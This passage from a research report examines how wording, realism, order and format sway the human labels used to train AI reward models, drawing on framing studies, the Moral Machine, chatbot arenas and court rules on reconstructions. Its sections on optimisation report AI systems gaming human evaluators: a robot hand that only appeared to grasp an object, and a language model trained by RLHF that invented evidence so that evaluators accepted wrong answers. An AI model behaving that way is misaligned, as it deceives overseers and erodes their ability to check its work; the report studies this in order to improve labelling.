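The hit-and-run experiment shows how much can depend on a single detail. The car park came from a precise laser scan, but Reichherzer and colleagues placed the car where an eyewitness said she had seen it, and they acknowledge that people dispute the reliability of such accounts. In the headset, the car looked as real as the scanned ground. Its position determined what the driver could see, and several participants used that view to reject his defence. If the witness had been wrong by a few metres, the correct view might have supported him. Posture can matter just as much in court,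 and the postures of the animated figures were in dispute in the Pennsylvania case Commonwealth v. Serge.

Forced detail is harmless when it doesn't affect the label. The colour of a pedestrian's coat is unlikely to change anyone's view of a collision, but her age or the direction she is facing might. Forced detail also matters less when the details that could affect the label come from a recording or a physics engine. The argument is therefore strongest against photorealistic video made from a short prompt.

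### What readers supply for themselves

One argument for more realistic scenarios is that when a scenario is sketchy, each person imagines their own details. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in traffic, makes this argument for virtual reality. People interpret written scenarios differently depending on their background knowledge, command of the language and culture, and a text often leaves out cues they would use in real life.

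This is a good reply, because a text gives the right average only if readers imagine the missing detail in the right proportions. Suppose half of them picture a flinch, although the true chance is 20 percent. Then 55 percent call the pass unsafe (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55). The video without a flinch gave 30 percent, which is closer to the correct 40 percent. An invented detail can therefore distort judgments less than a stereotype that many readers share.

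One advantage of text is that when readers picture different things, their disagreement can show the developer that something is missing, whereas a video may produce agreement without supplying any evidence. Projects that discard scenarios on which raters disagree, as ASIMOV-2.0 did, could keep the video and discard the text that could have revealed the gap.

### Do realistic conditions predict real choices?

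A second reply is that people don't always do what they say they would. Pucci and Gagliardi argue that virtual reality brings experiments closer to real moral decisions than questionnaires, which measure judgments that may not match actions. *The Virtual Reality Scenario Method* makes a related proposal for research on crime, and predicts that people who feel present in a scene will have stronger emotions, which will then influence what they intend to do.

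The footbridge results show that virtual reality and questionnaires produce different answers, but not which is closer to real life. Nobody can ethically test how many of the 63 percent would push a real man, and everyone wearing a headset knew that no one would die. Robots allow a better test because people can safely stand next to a real one. In one experiment described earlier, people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality, so immersive judgments don't always match real ones.

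Developers also need to decide which choice they want the label to predict. If they want to know how close a robot can pass before people feel uneasy, an immersive view probably gives better labels. De Heuvel and colleagues' robot kept a greater distance after learning from virtual-reality labels, which pedestrians may prefer. But a rule about whom a car should endanger ought to reflect what people think after consideration, so an impulsive answer makes a poor label for it, even if that answer accurately predicts what a frightened driver would do.

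### When to make a scenario more realistic

The case for realism is strongest when the question is about space or physical detail and the details come from measurements. In *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence*, Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues (2019) gave 91 mock jurors photographs, three-dimensional images or a 3D-printed model, and found that three-dimensional imaging helped them understand the technical language used in court. In Reichherzer's study, headset users rated the effort of interpreting the space at 2 out of 9, while the image group rated it at 7. An overseer judging whether a robot left enough room could benefit in the same way if the robot's logs record where everyone stood.

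More realism is likely to harm judgment when the label depends on something nobody recorded, or when the scene shows an injury irrelevant to the question. A plain diagram or a text with the line "it is not known whether she flinched" may then be the better format, even though overseers may find the scene harder to picture.

The effect of fidelity on its own remains the least certain, because the studies changed other things along with it. Salerno's colour photographs were more disgusting as well as more lifelike, and Sütfeld's street scenes replaced words with particular faces. No one in the crime-scene, dilemma or photograph experiments labelled an AI system's behaviour. A direct test could render one near miss from a physics engine twice, once with plain figures and once photorealistically, with the same viewpoint, timing and postures.

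## Do wording, order and context change the label?

A developer who chooses plain text still has to decide how to describe the events, which answers to offer and what the overseer sees beforehand. Psychologists have tested the effects of all these choices, though mostly on questions unrelated to machines.

### Lives saved or lives lost

The best-known framing experiment comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students imagined that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. In one version, which 152 students read, the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the first programme.

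Another 155 students read descriptions of the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the first programme, so the format effect was 50 percentage points.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that the wording determines whether people count lives saved, starting from 600 deaths, or lives lost, starting from none, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Square roots are a simple stand-in for this effect. Saving 200 people for certain scores √200, or 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 scores √600 ÷ 3, or 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. Counted as deaths, the certain programme scores −√400, or −20, and the gamble scores −⅔ × √600, or −16.3, so the gamble looks better.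 Their full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the diminishing weight of each life is enough to reverse the choice.

The effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in 36 samples with 6,271 people. The difference was statistically significant in 31 of the samples, but its overall size was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. We calculate that 0.60 standard deviations is a gap of roughly 29 percentage points at most.

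One attempt to replicate the framing effect during the COVID-19 pandemic failed. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) asked 1,000 Americans to choose between ways of loosening restrictions. Responses to the two framings differed by only about 5 points, which could be chance. His "saved" version used the wording 200 "of those 600 people", which may have made it easier to see that the two options had the same expected result. However, most of the other replications from 2020 that he collected found effects at least as large as the one in Klein's samples.

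The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the effect is a linguistic artefact, because "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. If so, the two versions described different programmes and people could reasonably choose differently. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) repeated the experiment with more precise wording and still found the effect.

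This result applies most directly to labels that compare a certain outcome with a gamble. Suppose an overseer is choosing between a driving policy that reliably prevents a third of expected injuries and one that might prevent all of them or none. Counting injuries prevented in the summary would probably push the overseer towards the reliable policy, and counting injuries suffered would push them towards the gamble. The delivery robot's near miss involves no such choice, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference it makes to write "avoided" instead of "nearly hit".

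### The answers on offer

The wording of the question can matter as much as the description. Klein and colleagues also repeated a 1941 survey in which 62 percent of Americans said the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent said it should forbid them. The gap was much larger in the new samples. Similarly, an overseer might be unwilling either to allow a robot to pass people at 40 centimetres or to forbid it.

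Researchers have argued for longer about answer options in studies of self-driving cars. For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built an online game that generated accident scenarios in which a car could not save everyone. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It varied nine factors, such as the age, gender and number of the people at risk, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones. Players also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly.

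Awad and colleagues checked whether language had influenced their comparison of countries, and found the same three groups of countries among players who used only the pictures. But this check could not show whether the answer options affected the results, because every player had to choose one of two options.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether adding a third option changes people's answers. They asked 1,129 people in the United States and Britain whether self-driving cars should, for example, kill men to save women or the reverse. Forced to choose, 87.7 percent said the car should save the women. Another 1,223 people could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9 percent did.

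These answers are compatible, since someone can think that gender should be irrelevant and still lean towards saving women if forced to choose. The problem arises when a developer treats the forced answer as a strong preference. Under the reward-model formula given earlier, a choice made 87.7 percent of the time corresponds to a difference in reward of nearly 2, however much people care about the choice. A car trained on those labels would learn to favour women, although only 2.1 percent of the second group wanted it to favour either gender.

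In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues argued that players who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results. They also objected that the first two answers used the word "kill" but the new third answer, equal treatment, did not, which made it sound more pleasant. Bigman and Gray had tried a blunter wording in a second study, which said that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

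The third objection rested on unpublished data. After playing, some people could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 of them, the strong preferences for saving more lives, the young, people crossing legally, and humans over pets all remained. The most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment, even though the same players had favoured high-status characters in the game.

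The sliders are weaker evidence than they appear, because some of their agreement with the game may come from their starting positions. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's own earlier choices, and Klein and colleagues found that a starting number strongly pulls people's estimates towards it. They tested this with facts such as the height of Mount Everest, but the same could happen with a slider.

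"Treat equally" also doesn't specify what the car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replaced it with three specific rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Their 102 participants chose the impartial option 76 percent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 percent when it meant choosing at random and 61 percent for alternating.

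For gender, most people favored impartiality under every wording except the forced choice. Support was 97.9 percent in Bigman and Gray's first study, 92.6 percent in their second and 89.5 percent with the specific rules, so a developer could reasonably rely on that result. For age, the corresponding figures were 77, 61 and 41 percent, so impartiality had majority support in the first two cases but not the third. The samples differed too, and Paulo and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly. But a developer who wants to know whether cars should spare children first can't get a reliable answer from any one of these wordings.

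### What came before

Overseers usually judge more than one scenario, and the order could affect their labels. Psychologists distinguish a primacy effect, in which the first item has the most influence, from a recency effect, in which the last one does. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reviews experiments on the order of evidence within a trial. Most found recency effects, some found primacy effects and some found both.

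Norris (2013), in *Order Effects in Animated Sequences of Computer-Generated Evidence (CGE)*, showed participants an animated road accident from three viewpoints in different orders. He found some order effects, but they were "far from uniform", which suggests that a developer could not remove them with one standard correction.

In *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking*, 60 mock jurors watched a criminal trial and a civil trial, and the order did not predict either verdict. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large effect, and two long, unrelated trials are a poor model for a hundred similar clips. An early judgment may also influence a later one. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which a tentative verdict affected the final one. An overseer who marks a clip "unsafe" halfway through might likewise keep that label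 after the robot recovers.

The clearest evidence that earlier behaviour affects a label comes from people training a virtual dog. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited online workers to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

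After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog made three trips. On the first two it behaved as described, but on the third it took the detour in every group. All participants saw the same first step on that third trip, and the researchers compared the groups' feedback on it.

| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
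|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to reward the step, while those who had seen an alright or good dog tended to punish it. The alright and good groups did not differ significantly. We can't separate the effect of the dog's earlier trips from that of the word "bad", because every participant got both.

A standard reward model treats a label as depending only on the step being judged, so it cannot account for this history. If it were trained on equal numbers of labels from these three groups, it would score the step at about −6.4, even though one group meant to encourage it. New labels from people who had mostly seen bad dogs would raise the score, although the step had not changed.

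MacGlashan and colleagues don't regard such feedback as a mistake. Good trainers praise an improvement and stop praising it once the animal has mastered it. They suggest that people judge an action by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

advantage = value of this action − average value of the learner's usual behaviour.

Suppose, with invented values, that the bad route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good one. Advantage therefore accounts for the change of sign, but not for why participants punished the alright dog for doing what it had done before. Perhaps they were impatient with its lack of progress. MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm based on advantage and used it to train a physical robot in five behaviours.

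An overseer who labels clips of unrelated robots has no single learner to compare with, but might judge each clip against the preceding ones. Methods such as ReQueST, which deliberately searches for clips with low predicted reward, would make this more likely. The overseer might label a clumsy but harmless manoeuvre "good" after ten crashes, but not after ten smooth drives. Asking people to compare two clips directly should reduce the problem, since each clip comes with another to judge it against.

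### Who acted and who made the scenario

The source named for a statement can change how people respond to it. Klein and colleagues showed participants a quotation attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Agreement was 0.32 standard deviations higher when the quotation was attributed to Washington, although the difference was significant in only about half of the samples and was stronger in the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because the same sentence can mean different things coming from a president and from a terrorist.

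A tag such as "AI-generated" would also give overseers information. It might lead them to blame a vanishing object on the video model rather than the robot, which would often be correct. But it might make a realistic injury seem less serious because nobody was hurt. We can't infer from the quotation experiment which reaction would be stronger, since it involved neither AI nor safety judgments.

Calling the actor a robot rather than a person could also change the label. Bigman and Gray cite research in which people preferred that machines not make important ethical decisions. An overseer who shares that view might object to "the robot chose to swerve towards the kerb" but accept the same sentence about a human courier. In Kallioinen and colleagues' online study, viewpoint affected judgments of human drivers more than judgments of self-driving cars, so the actor's identity may also change how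 much other parts of the format matter. None of these participants were labelling behaviour to train an AI system, so the size of the effect on such labels is uncertain.

### Two descriptions of one near miss

Here are two ways to describe the delivery robot's near miss, both of which would probably pass as neutral:

> A pedestrian stepped out of a doorway into the path of a delivery robot. The robot braked, steered around her and passed 40 centimetres away.

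> A delivery robot was travelling along a pavement as a pedestrian left a building. It braked, swerved and came within 40 centimetres of her.

The first begins with the pedestrian and puts her in the robot's path, which makes her look responsible for the danger. The second begins with the moving robot and doesn't mention who got in whose way. An overseer who thinks "unsafe" implies the robot is at fault could label the two differently because of the wording alone.

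"Steered around" suggests control, while "swerved" suggests an emergency. The difference is partly factual, and one could check it by looking in the robot's log for how sharply the wheels turned. The last phrases use the same number, but "passed at a distance of" presents it as room the robot left, and "came within" presents it as an intrusion. They also aren't strictly equivalent, because a robot that passes at 30 centimetres has also come within 40. Mandel raised the same kind of objection to "200 people will be saved".

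The first two differences probably matter more, because they change what the overseer believes happened. But if the second description received more "unsafe" labels, we would have to change the phrases one at a time to tell which was responsible.

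## What happens when people label AI behaviour, and when a model learns from their labels?

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by repeatedly showing a person two short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The same method trained the robot hand mentioned earlier, which won approval without grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the hand had moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

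The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The post gives no figures for how often people made the mistake before or after, so this is only an anecdote. People misread the picture, and training strengthened the behaviour they had approved, although nobody had programmed the hand to deceive them.

Much of the later research on presentation in AI labelling uses chatbot answers, because text is easy to vary and websites have collected large numbers of votes on them. Labelling these answers is similar to labelling generated scenarios. People are supposed to judge the substance, but length, layout and tone may influence them, as a camera angle might in a video.

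### Tone, length and lists

A confident tone can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with hidden instructions. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers, acting as experts, also checked a sample. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

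| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the crowdworkers found fewer errors and the experts found more. The hidden instructions also changed what the answers said, so this isn't purely an effect of format. The cautious answers, for example, tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The expert figures help account for these differences, but the experts checked only 300 answers across five writing styles, so each figure is based on at most about 60 answers. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2 and 25 percent.

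Hosking and colleagues found that the questionnaire also affected scores. When workers checked an answer for specific errors before rating its overall quality, their ratings followed those errors more closely than the ratings of workers who judged quality alone. In another test, workers saw some answers paired with the wrong question. They marked these answers down for factual errors too, although the mismatch didn't make the statements in them any less true. A bad first impression probably spread to the other ratings. Similarly, someone who dislikes a jerky, artificial-looking clip might also give the robot's driving a lower score.

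In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Voters also tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks. Those answers may simply have been better, so for each feature the researchers also made 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that feature. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, chose the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time and the version with a list about 76 percent of the time.

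Only AI models judged these matched pairs, so the results show that format affects GPT-4's judgments but not whether it affects people's. The votes suggest that people share some of GPT-4's format preferences, though usually less strongly. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not. A developer who replaces human labellers with a model may therefore swap one set of format effects for another.

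### Rankings that adjust for style

Arenas, websites like Chatbot Arena, turn votes into rankings with the same formula that reward models use. Many now add terms to it for how an answer looks. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which compares code suggestions, adjusts for their length and the user's waiting time, and finds that this hardly changes the models' tiers. *DSArena* (2026), which compares data analyses, adjusts for position in the comparison and examines how features of the report relate to users' choices.

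The largest of these analyses suggests that small format effects can change a ranking substantially. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government arena. When bold text was considered alone, one standard deviation more of it was associated with 27 percent higher odds of winning. This fell to 19 percent after adjusting for headings, lists, emojis and code blocks, and to 11 percent after also adjusting for length and language. With 11 percent higher odds, the answer with more bold text would win an otherwise even contest 52.6 percent of the time. Yet the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, including one that fell 48 places. Small effects can matter this much because a model that uses heavy formatting in nearly every answer gets the same advantage in nearly every vote.

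Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests of ability and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better. A long answer may win because it is more thorough or only because it seems so, and adjusting for length removes some of both effects. The researchers recommend publishing the two rankings side by side.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *RSI Arena*. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that had a winner. It won 57 percent when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81 percent when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. A reference chatbot from the chipmaker NVIDIA led the best of the ten by 21 points, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning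 64 percent of votes. Adjusting for length and formatting erased this lead.

Some of the voters' preference for length was surely reasonable rather than biased. Half of the answers from the lowest-rated chatbot were 61 tokens (words or parts of words) or shorter, and a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters.

The estimated weight of each feature also changed over time. In a second round of voting, held after the agents had retrained their chatbots, the weight of length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while the weight of bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The estimates are imprecise, and both the questions and the chatbots had changed, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer can't safely measure a format's effect once and reuse the figure in every later project.

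Some projects include the format of generated video in their scores rather than adjusting for it. The GigaWorld-1 scores, for example, combine the robot's success with the fidelity of the video.

### Changing the display, the training or the question

Arena votes can't show whether length itself sways voters, because longer answers also differ in substance. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the behaviour the same and changed what labellers saw, learned or read. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on a reward model built from human labels.) Participants learned the rules of a simple delivery game in which a vehicle moves across a grid, then compared pairs of short paths. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers knew how many points each path earned.

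Two people can know the rules perfectly and still disagree about which path is better. Suppose the vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which is four moves away. On path A, it spends three moves going in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. On path B, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a score of −3. Path A has the better score so far, but path B shows better decisions, because the vehicle on path B needs only one more move to finish, for a final total of 46, while the one on path A needs seven, for a total of 42.

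Researchers call the score within the clip its partial return, and the shortfall from the best possible play its regret. A reward model has to assume that people judge by one standard or the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could move people towards a chosen standard in three ways:

- Display. Of 124 participants, some saw each path's score, some saw its regret and some saw neither. Nobody told them to use the number, but their choices shifted significantly towards whichever one was on the screen.
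- Training. Ten people learned to calculate and compare scores, ten learned to do the same with regret, and ten got no such training. Both kinds of training worked. When other participants had the training and then labelled a different game, about a spaceship, only the lesson about scores carried over.
- The question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards the score. The shift from the question about decisions was not significant.

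Changing the question had a less predictable effect in a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant change was that people shifted towards judging the quality of its decisions.

Every group within an experiment saw the same paths, so these effects come from the format. Participants could in principle have worked out the displayed numbers from the rules. But the groups in the last two experiments were very small, and the statistical tests appear to treat each label as a separate observation, although each person in the training experiment gave 50 labels. The results are therefore better evidence that such effects exist than of how large they are.

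The changes also affected what an AI system learned. In most experiments, a system trained on the new labels reached near-optimal play more often than one trained on ordinary labels, if the training method assumed the same standard as the labellers. The exception was the group that had learned to compare scores, whose labels led to relatively poor play.

People don't always follow the scores they are shown. The five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* could see the true scores above the animations, but sometimes preferred the lower-scoring robot movement. They had been told to use the scores only when they were unsure, which may explain these choices.

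People's beliefs about what their labels are for can also affect how they label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who thought their answers would shape an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. A sentence such as "your answers will train a robot" is therefore part of the framing.

None of these experiments changed the rendering. The nearest test of that is still de Heuvel and colleagues' comparison of virtual reality with flat video, which had no same-format baseline. The renderings used in robot labelling can be greatly simplified. In *CRED* (2026), people chose between simulated robot paths drawn as arrows over a picture of the scene, and the researchers then used the resulting reward models on physical robots. A plain arrow shows the robot's route but not whether it slowed down near a person. Everyone saw arrows, so we can't tell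 from this study whether video would have led to different choices.

### A choice model with a format term

The usual mathematical account of these labels has no place for any of this. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give its general form. A person tends to choose the option with the higher reward, and a number β measures how reliably they do so. For two clips, this becomes

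P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)),

where r is the value of the events in each clip and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. The reward-model formula at the start of the report is the case β = 1. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, still use the same account.

Lowering β lets the model account for careless or uncertain labellers, but not for labellers who are swayed by format. If B is better by 0.5, the model predicts that people will choose A 38 percent of the time when β is 1 and 44 percent when β is 0.5. As β falls towards zero, the figure approaches 50 percent but never passes it, so the model can't represent a format that leads most people to choose A.

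A format term changes that. With β set to 1 again,

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ(f_A − f_B)).

Here f measures some aspect of how each clip looks, such as its realism, and γ measures how strongly that aspect sways judgments. The arenas use the same formula, except for differences in scaling, to adjust for style.

Suppose again that B is better by 0.5. When both clips look equally realistic, the format term is zero and people choose A with probability σ(−0.5), or 38 percent. Suppose instead that A looks more realistic by one unit and that γ = 0.8. The sum in the brackets becomes −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and people choose A with probability σ(0.3), or 57 percent. The format effect is about 20 percentage points, which is enough to make most people choose the worse behaviour.

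The 0.8 is invented and is large compared with the effects measured for text. The French result for bold text corresponds to a γ of about 0.10 per standard deviation, which would raise A's share of choices only from 38 to 40 percent. The second-round estimate for length in *RSI Arena* was 0.39, which would raise it to 47 percent. Neither effect would make A the majority choice unless the clips differed by more than one standard deviation or B's advantage were smaller. I don't know of a figure for realism in robot videos that we could use instead.

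### What the reward model learns

An ordinary reward model has no γ. If it is trained on labels in which people chose A 57 percent of the time, it scores A's behaviour as better by 0.3, when it is actually worse by 0.5. Nobody could detect the mistake from the 57 percent alone, because a real advantage of 0.3 would produce the same figure. To separate the effect of the look from that of the behaviour, a project needs pairs in which the two vary independently.

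Suppose first that the reward model's input contains only the events, such as positions and speeds, and that A is rendered more realistically in half of the pairs and B in the other half. People choose A 57 percent of the time when A looks more realistic and 21 percent of the time when B does. The average is 39 percent, close to the 38 percent for clips that look alike. The reward model still ranks B above A, though it estimates the gap at 0.43 instead of 0.5. Format acts mostly as noise, and more labels would reduce its effect on the ranking.

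But how realistic a clip looks may be correlated with the behaviour it shows. For example, the video model might render fast, smooth driving like A's more realistically than hesitant driving like B's. If A has the realistic rendering in four pairs out of five, people choose A slightly more than half of the time, and the ranking reverses. If A always has it, they choose A 57 percent of the time. More labels would only increase the reward model's confidence that fast, smooth driving is better.

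A reward model that takes pictures or text can also learn to reward the format itself. It may give the realistic clip a bonus of about 0.8 even if good and bad behaviour were shown realistically equally often. This bonus does little harm while every clip looks alike, but it matters if the reward model later scores behaviour that can affect how a clip looks.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn to prefer lists from a small share of its training labels. They removed every pair with lists from a set of training data, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51 percent of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. The reward model chose the list 77.5 percent of the time when these pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, and 71.5 percent of the time when they made up 0.14 percent.

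This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers had first removed all the other examples that could have taught the model about lists. In ordinary data, some answers with lists lose their comparisons, which would weaken the model's preference for lists. However, a labelling project could easily have a similar gap. If only a few clips show a robot at night and people dislike all of them, the reward model has no other evidence about darkness.

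### What happens under optimisation

A format effect that would be harmless in a survey can grow when an AI system trains against the reward model, because improving the presentation is often easier than improving the substance. With the numbers above, one extra unit of realism raises the reward as much as improving behaviour by 0.8.

When Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train chatbots, the chatbots produced more bold text and lists. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained no bold text or lists. The increase was largest with training methods in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers and getting new scores, because its answers can keep shifting toward whatever the reward model overvalues.

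Training a model on human judgments can also make human checking less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model that imitated human judgments. Then 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but the evaluators agreed with it more often.

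The most informative comparison covers the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had only two possible answers, so the model must have given the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument had changed. Evaluators accepted the wrong answer 41.0 percent of the time before training and 65.1 percent afterwards. With a different reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, that rate rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent.

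The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write consistent arguments with subtle flaws. This goes well beyond format, since an invented quotation is a false statement. But as with the robot hand, training on human approval made a failure look more like a success.

Training on human votes doesn't always make a chatbot's answers longer. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, each agent received between 213 and 276 comparisons involving its own chatbot, with no hint about what they contained, and used them to retrain it. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and it went from 207 points behind the NVIDIA chatbot to 35 behind. Those figures are adjusted for style, so the chatbot had probably improved in other ways too. Another gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length. The best chatbot from the first round stayed level with NVIDIA's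 while its median answer shrank from 519 to 305 tokens.

Even without text to format, a robot can learn where to stand relative to the camera, as the hand did, or learn to prefer movements that a simulator draws cleanly. The risk is greater when the system also plans inside the simulator that produced the labelled clips, as Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing car did. It can then steer towards imagined situations that the reward model scores highly because of a flaw in the picture.

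### Could picture quality stand in for danger?

Even when people ignore the format, a reward model can learn from it, as Kazantzidis and colleagues' results with a recoloured racing game suggest. In generated scenarios, picture quality could cause a more serious problem of this kind. The argument below is an inference from how these systems work, and none of the studies cited here tested it.

Generators learn from recordings, which contain few dangerous events. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random behaviour, and note that developers could instead use safe demonstrations by experts, which would contain even fewer. A model usually reproduces common scenes better than rare ones, so it is more likely to blur or distort a collision than an ordinary drive. Methods such as ReQueST then search for clips with low predicted reward, which adds many dangerous scenes to the set that people label.

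In an invented example, a project labels 200 clips, half of them dangerous. The generator blurs 80 of the dangerous clips and 10 of the safe ones, and the labellers judge all 200 correctly. A reward model that relied only on blur would agree with the labellers on 170 clips, or 85 percent, and would look like a fairly good detector of danger. But a real robot's camera can take a sharp picture of a child about to step in front of the robot, and this reward model would classify the scene as safe.

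The problem in this example arises because danger and blur appear together in the clips. The labellers made no mistakes, so γ is zero, and more careful labelling would not prevent the problem.

This might not happen, for several reasons. Real reward models have better cues than blur, such as a car on the grass, and may rely on those. The link could also run the other way. Online footage may include many crashes, because people like to share them, so a large video model trained on it might render a crash better than a dull near miss. Instructions to labellers can also reverse what the reward model learns. If the dangerous clips were the blurry ones, Rahtz and colleagues' rule of giving 0 to anything too blurry to follow would have taught the reward model that blur is harmless.

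A system that learned to avoid blur might even be safer in some situations. If it plans inside the simulator, blur marks the places where the simulator had little training data, and caution is sensible there. However, the system would also avoid rare but harmless things, and avoiding blur would not protect it from dangers that the simulator renders clearly.

Developers can check the first step of the argument before training by measuring each clip's sharpness and testing whether sharpness alone predicts the label "unsafe". If it predicts the label no better than chance, blur can't be a stand-in for danger in those clips, though another visual flaw could be.

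If sharpness predicts the label, the next test is to make a blurred copy of each sharp clip and give both versions to the reward model, as Zhang and colleagues did with lists. Both versions show the same events, so they should get the same score. People should label the clips too, with each person seeing only one version of each clip. If their labels also change with blur, at least part of the problem is how people respond to the picture. If people give both versions the same label but the reward model scores them differently, the model has learned to use picture quality as a sign of danger.

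## What presentation standards have courts adopted for computer reconstructions?

American courts have set conditions for computer reconstructions, covering what the images must match, what the other side may see beforehand and what the judge tells the jury. Courts use these conditions in place of a direct test, since a judge can't show an exhibit to two groups of jurors and compare their verdicts before deciding whether to allow it. *Crime Seen* (2002), a report on forensic animation, dates the first example to a Bronx car accident trial in 1984, so courts have had about four decades to work on these conditions.

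### Animation, simulation and the drafting tool

Courts treat animations, which illustrate a witness's account, differently from simulations, which use a computer to work out what happened. The California Supreme Court used this distinction in *People v. Duenas* (2012). Plaintiff Magazine's *Animation will play a bigger role at trial, post-Duenas* applies it to a train that derails and exposes people in a canyon to toxic chemicals. If an expert has concluded how the train left the rails and an artist draws it, the result is an animation. If experts build a model of the canyon to calculate how much of the chemicals reached the plaintiff, the result is a simulation, because they could not form an opinion without the model.

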